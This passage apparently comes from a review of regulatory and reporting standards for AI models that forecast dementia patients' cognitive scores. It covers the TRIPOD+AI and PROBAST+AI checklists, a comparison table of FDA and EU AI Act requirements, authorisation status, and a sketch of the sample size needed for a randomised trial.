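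Two academic standards are more specific about statistics, though neither is legally binding. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report, including calibration, the handling of missing data, and performance in key subgroups. PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's methods are sound. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, including which participants they left out and how they dealt with missing values. A reader who applied those questions would have concerns about Ma and colleagues' removal of patients whose scores improved, and about Mobeirek and Mao's imputation before splitting the data.

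| | Uncertainty | Subgroups | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Confidence intervals for performance | Performance in relevant groups | Monitoring plan recommended |
| EU AI Act | Stated level of accuracy | Performance in specific groups, where appropriate | Monitoring required |
| TRIPOD+AI | Calibration, and confidence intervals for performance | Performance in key groups | Outside its scope |
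| PROBAST+AI | Whether the evaluation was sound | Whether participants represent the intended patients | Outside its scope |

None of these documents sets a minimum coverage for patients' prediction intervals. A developer could report a mean MMSE error of 2.0 points, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.1, and give results by sex and race without checking whether the model's 90% prediction intervals contain 90% of patients' scores. If a model is promoted for its uncertainty estimates, regulators could reasonably ask for the coverage and average width of its intervals in each major group, measured in patients from clinics that did not supply the training data.

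### Authorisation and trials

As of late 2026, no regulator appears to have authorised a tool that forecasts a person's future MMSE, ADAS-Cog or CDR-SB score for use in care. The closest is probably Darmiyan's BrainSee, which the FDA authorised in January 2024. It uses an MRI scan and cognitive tests to estimate the chance that someone with memory-related MCI will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years, so it forecasts a diagnosis rather than a score. The EMA's opinion on PROCOVA covers a way of analysing trials and does not authorise using the forecasts for individual patients.

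Also, no randomised trial seems to have tested whether showing doctors and patients a forecast of a cognitive score improves care. The Dutch ADappt study tested only whether clinics could use its tools.

Such a trial need not be enormous. Suppose that 31% of patients near a treatment limit normally lose their eligibility within a year, and that faster referral based on a forecast could reduce this to 21%. A trial that randomly assigned individual patients would need about 300 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomly assigning whole clinics would require more people, but it would keep doctors from applying what they learn from the forecasts to patients in the comparison group. The trial should also record ARIA, unnecessary scans and distress, since treating more people sooner will expose more of them to the drugs' risks.
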